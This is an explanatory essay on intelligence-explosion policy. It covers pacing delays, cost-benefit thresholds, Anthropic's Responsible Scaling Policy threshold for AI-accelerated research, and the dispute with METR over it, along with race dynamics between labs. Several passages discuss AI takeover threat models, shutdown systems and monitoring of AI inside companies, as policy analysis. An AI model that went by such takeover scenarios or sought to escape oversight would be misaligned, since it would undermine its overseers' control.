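In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith questioned whether the debate about an explosion helps anyone decide what to do. If an explosion starts at some level of capability, he argued, AI will reach that level sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress would only move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. A complete halt would prevent the explosion, but Smith doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He cites Vinge's argument that automation gives such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would hand them to someone else. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

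The value of a few extra years depends on what people could do with them. Suppose safety researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a way to keep superintelligence under control. Their chance of success is 41 per cent in five years and 65 per cent in ten, so Smith's delay from 2032 to 2037 would be very valuable. But if the researchers need the newest AI systems, slower progress in AI would slow their work too. In the worst case, halving the pace of AI would halve the pace of safety research, and the delay would not improve their chance of success.

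Other work doesn't have to wait for a new AI system. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement*, which appeared on Smith's own blog, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use of the time. Builders can already install locks and air filters.

A slowdown could also apply to the intelligence explosion itself. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced an experimental waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

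For example, suppose the first generation of machines takes 12 months to develop, the second six, the third three, and so on.

| Wait after each generation | Time for 8 generations | Time for 16 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| 14 days | 28 months | 31 months |
| 90 days | 48 months | 71 months |

Without a wait, this is a version of Chalmers's speed explosion, with infinitely many generations in two years. A wait of any length prevents that, and a 90-day wait would also give people nearly four more years to react before the sixteenth generation. The calculation assumes that machines improve only when a laboratory trains a new model and that every laboratory obeys the rule. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own version of the rule and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

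Smith's other objection is that an explosion might not look very different from the progress we already have. In about three years, AI systems went from failing at simple addition to solving problems beyond any mathematician, and people don't call that an explosion. He also points out that companies tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough, so even smooth progress can have sudden effects.

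He is right that many plans would be the same in both cases. Someone who loses a job to AI needs the same help whether the AI came from steady progress or an explosion. The difference matters more for the balance of power. If two laboratories are three months apart and both keep a steady pace, the gap stays at three months. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold, it will make 30 months of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the point where the speed-up began. GovAI lists this among the main dangers, because a company or state with such a lead could escape the checks that others place on it.

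### If an explosion is unlikely

Thorstad, who rejects the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, thinks doubt about it should make several policies less urgent. One is the windfall clause, which commits AI companies to redistribute profits above a certain level. If an intelligence explosion were coming, he argues, a few companies might soon control most of the world economy, and governments should make enormous efforts to introduce such clauses today. If growth is slower, the clauses are still important, but governments have more time to introduce them.

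Individuals face a similar choice. Some companies offer to freeze people's bodies in the hope that future technology will upload their minds. The longer that technology takes, the more likely the company is to go out of business first. Preserving someone who is still alive might work better, but the process is fatal, so the decision depends heavily on when the person expects a singularity.

Thorstad also applies his doubts to the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. In that argument, an explosion explains how a single system could become powerful enough to take over the world. Anyone who drops the explosion has to answer three harder questions:

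- How would one system take control if its rivals had years to compete with it and people had years to react?
- How could it cause an existential catastrophe with ordinary powers, such as hacking and money? Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough.
- Why should people act now, when later generations will know more and have more money?

He adds that safety methods designed for the rule-based AI of earlier decades might be useless for today's systems, and that today's methods might be useless for whatever comes next.

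These are fair questions to ask of an argument about human extinction, but planners also try to prevent disasters that would leave most people alive, so the second matters less to them. The third is most convincing if dangerous systems are fifty years away. It is much weaker for the next few years, because safety researchers can test methods on systems that already help to build their successors. Thorstad's conclusions follow only if the probability of an intelligence explosion is too low to justify preparing for one.

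### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose that a measure costs C and averts a loss L, but only if an explosion occurs. If the probability of an explosion is p, the measure averts pL on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C/L

Many measures would also bring some benefit, B, without an explosion. The condition is then

p > (C − B)/L

The next table applies this to four measures, using invented figures in millions of dollars. L is the extra loss averted if an explosion occurs.

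| Measure | C | B | L | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track how much AI research AI does | 10 | 15 | 200 | 0 |
| Protect AI systems from theft | 100 | 80 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Build a way to shut down dangerous research | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Pause all advanced AI research for six months | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

Tracking is worthwhile even if AI improves slowly, because regulators would still find the information useful. The shutdown system is worthwhile only if AI improves quickly. Someone who puts the probability of fast change at 5 per cent should support the first two measures, and someone who puts it at 25 per cent should support all four, so they can agree on the first two without agreeing on the probability. In GovAI's paper, the recommendations on visibility are most like the first row, and a speed limit is more like the last.

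L has to be the loss the measure would avert, which is usually much smaller than the loss from the whole disaster. If a shutdown system would reduce the expected damage from a $100 billion disaster by 1 per cent, L is $1 billion, as in the table. Using $100 billion instead would lower the threshold from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent and make a doubtful measure look well worth its cost.

Even if a measure passes the test, it may be better to delay it. At a probability of 15 per cent, building the shutdown system now has an expected net benefit of $50 million. The government could instead wait and build the system only if a warning comes. Assuming no false alarms, the expected net benefit of waiting would be $135 million if a timely warning were certain, because the government would probably never have to pay for the system. If the chance of a timely warning were only 30 per cent, the benefit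 would fall to about $40 million. Waiting is therefore better when that chance is above about 37 per cent.

This accounts for much of the disagreement between Thorstad, who is willing to leave some work to later generations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, who stress how early some opportunities close. It also makes tracking more valuable, because tracking makes a timely warning more likely.

The rule is harder to use when the probability is tiny and the loss is huge. If someone asks for $1 million to avert a loss worth $1 quadrillion, the threshold is one in a billion. Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish that from one in a trillion, which would be a thousand times too low. Someone else could ask for the same money by describing a loss a thousand times larger. At such low probabilities, it may not be clear whether a measure helps. A pause might be as likely to cause a disaster as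 to prevent one, because it could let a more reckless country take the lead.

It seems better for planners to ask what evidence supports a very small probability than to ignore every probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. They could then give little weight to an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A cut-off would let someone divide a risk of one in 100,000 into twenty causes, each with a probability of one in two million, and ignore them all. The figures that people give for an intelligence explosion, from Chalmers's illustrative 1 per cent upwards, are far larger than one in a million. The problem of very small probabilities therefore mainly affects people who defend expensive measures by saying that almost any probability is enough.

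### Turning the idea into a threshold

To act on a warning, people have to agree in advance what counts as one. Anthropic has tried to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it plans to adopt as its AI becomes more capable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that AI can meet the policy's threshold for automated research in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a twofold acceleration due to AI, which has several parts:

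- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at its baseline pace.
- The baseline takes account of the fastest sustained progress that the company made before AI contributed much to research.
- AI has plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

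These conditions make an explosion easier to detect by specifying a baseline and a cause, and the last one helps to distinguish a self-reinforcing process from a one-off improvement. The factor of two is still a choice, since nothing special happens to a feedback loop when progress doubles in speed, but a company that waited for a factor of ten might have no time left to act.

Doubling the overall pace of progress also requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important to software, labour has to become more productive by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

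### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic and outside researchers have disagreed about whether the company has reached a twofold acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which published its investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, but she didn't take part in it or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Acceleration was less than twofold |
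| 2 November | Anthropic, in a stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, on the August report | It might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | It seems to have crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | This model alone has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended filing | It has met the threshold |

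Anthropic based the last of these statements on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It can therefore hold that it has met the threshold although Mythos 5.2 has not. Expectations are worth counting because the research behind an acceleration is months old by the time test scores reveal it, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had recognized one acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

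METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold of 2 in July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so nobody could use it to decide whether extra safeguards were necessary. It would make more sense to introduce the cheaper safeguards once crossing the threshold becomes reasonably likely, and the expensive ones only when the evidence is stronger.

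An earlier dispute shows why the evidence should be public. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it.

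Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, where the latest dated entry was still the August report.

Crossing the threshold calls for closer monitoring and testing but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

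Other companies may prefer another measure. *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed using it to pace progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If companies used the same text, perplexity would be easier to compare over time than results from a changing set of tests. But it doesn't show whether people or machines made the improvement.

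### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast of an intelligence explosion can affect whether one happens, because the people who could cause it read the forecast. Suppose two laboratories can each race or wait. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 10. If both race or both wait, they share the prize. Each laboratory that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that hurts both. The table shows the average result for one laboratory.

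| | Waits, disaster costs 20 | Races, disaster costs 20 | Waits, disaster costs 60 | Races, disaster costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival waits | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Rival races | −2 | 1 | −6 | −7 |

If the loss from a disaster is 20, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both laboratories therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. If the loss is 60, waiting is better whatever the rival does. The better choice changes from racing to waiting at a loss of 50, which is five times the prize. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually emphasise both the danger, which encourages restraint, and the rewards of being first, which encourage a race.

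In his essay of 30 November, for example, Amodei wants to slow down enough to develop AI safely. But in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says that stopping is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Governments could draw more dangerous conclusions from the same forecast. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict, and recommends that states clarify beforehand how deterrence would apply.

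The calls for restraint have had some effect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, as The Indian Express reports, though President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

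A delay does little to discourage a race if rivals can't see it. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders have to take the company's word for both. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but the essay may have had little to do with the rise, because index funds also had to buy the stock.

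According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modelled its earlier proposal for a global agreement to slow or pause AI on nuclear missile treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but a training run is harder to identify from outside a data centre. That problem would probably have to be solved before more than one country would slow or pause AI.

A warning that prevents what it predicts will also look wrong afterwards. If laboratories slow down in 2027 and no intelligence explosion follows, some people will credit the slowdown and others will conclude there was never any danger. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by publishing two forecasts in advance, one for a slowdown and one for no slowdown, so that events will test one of them.
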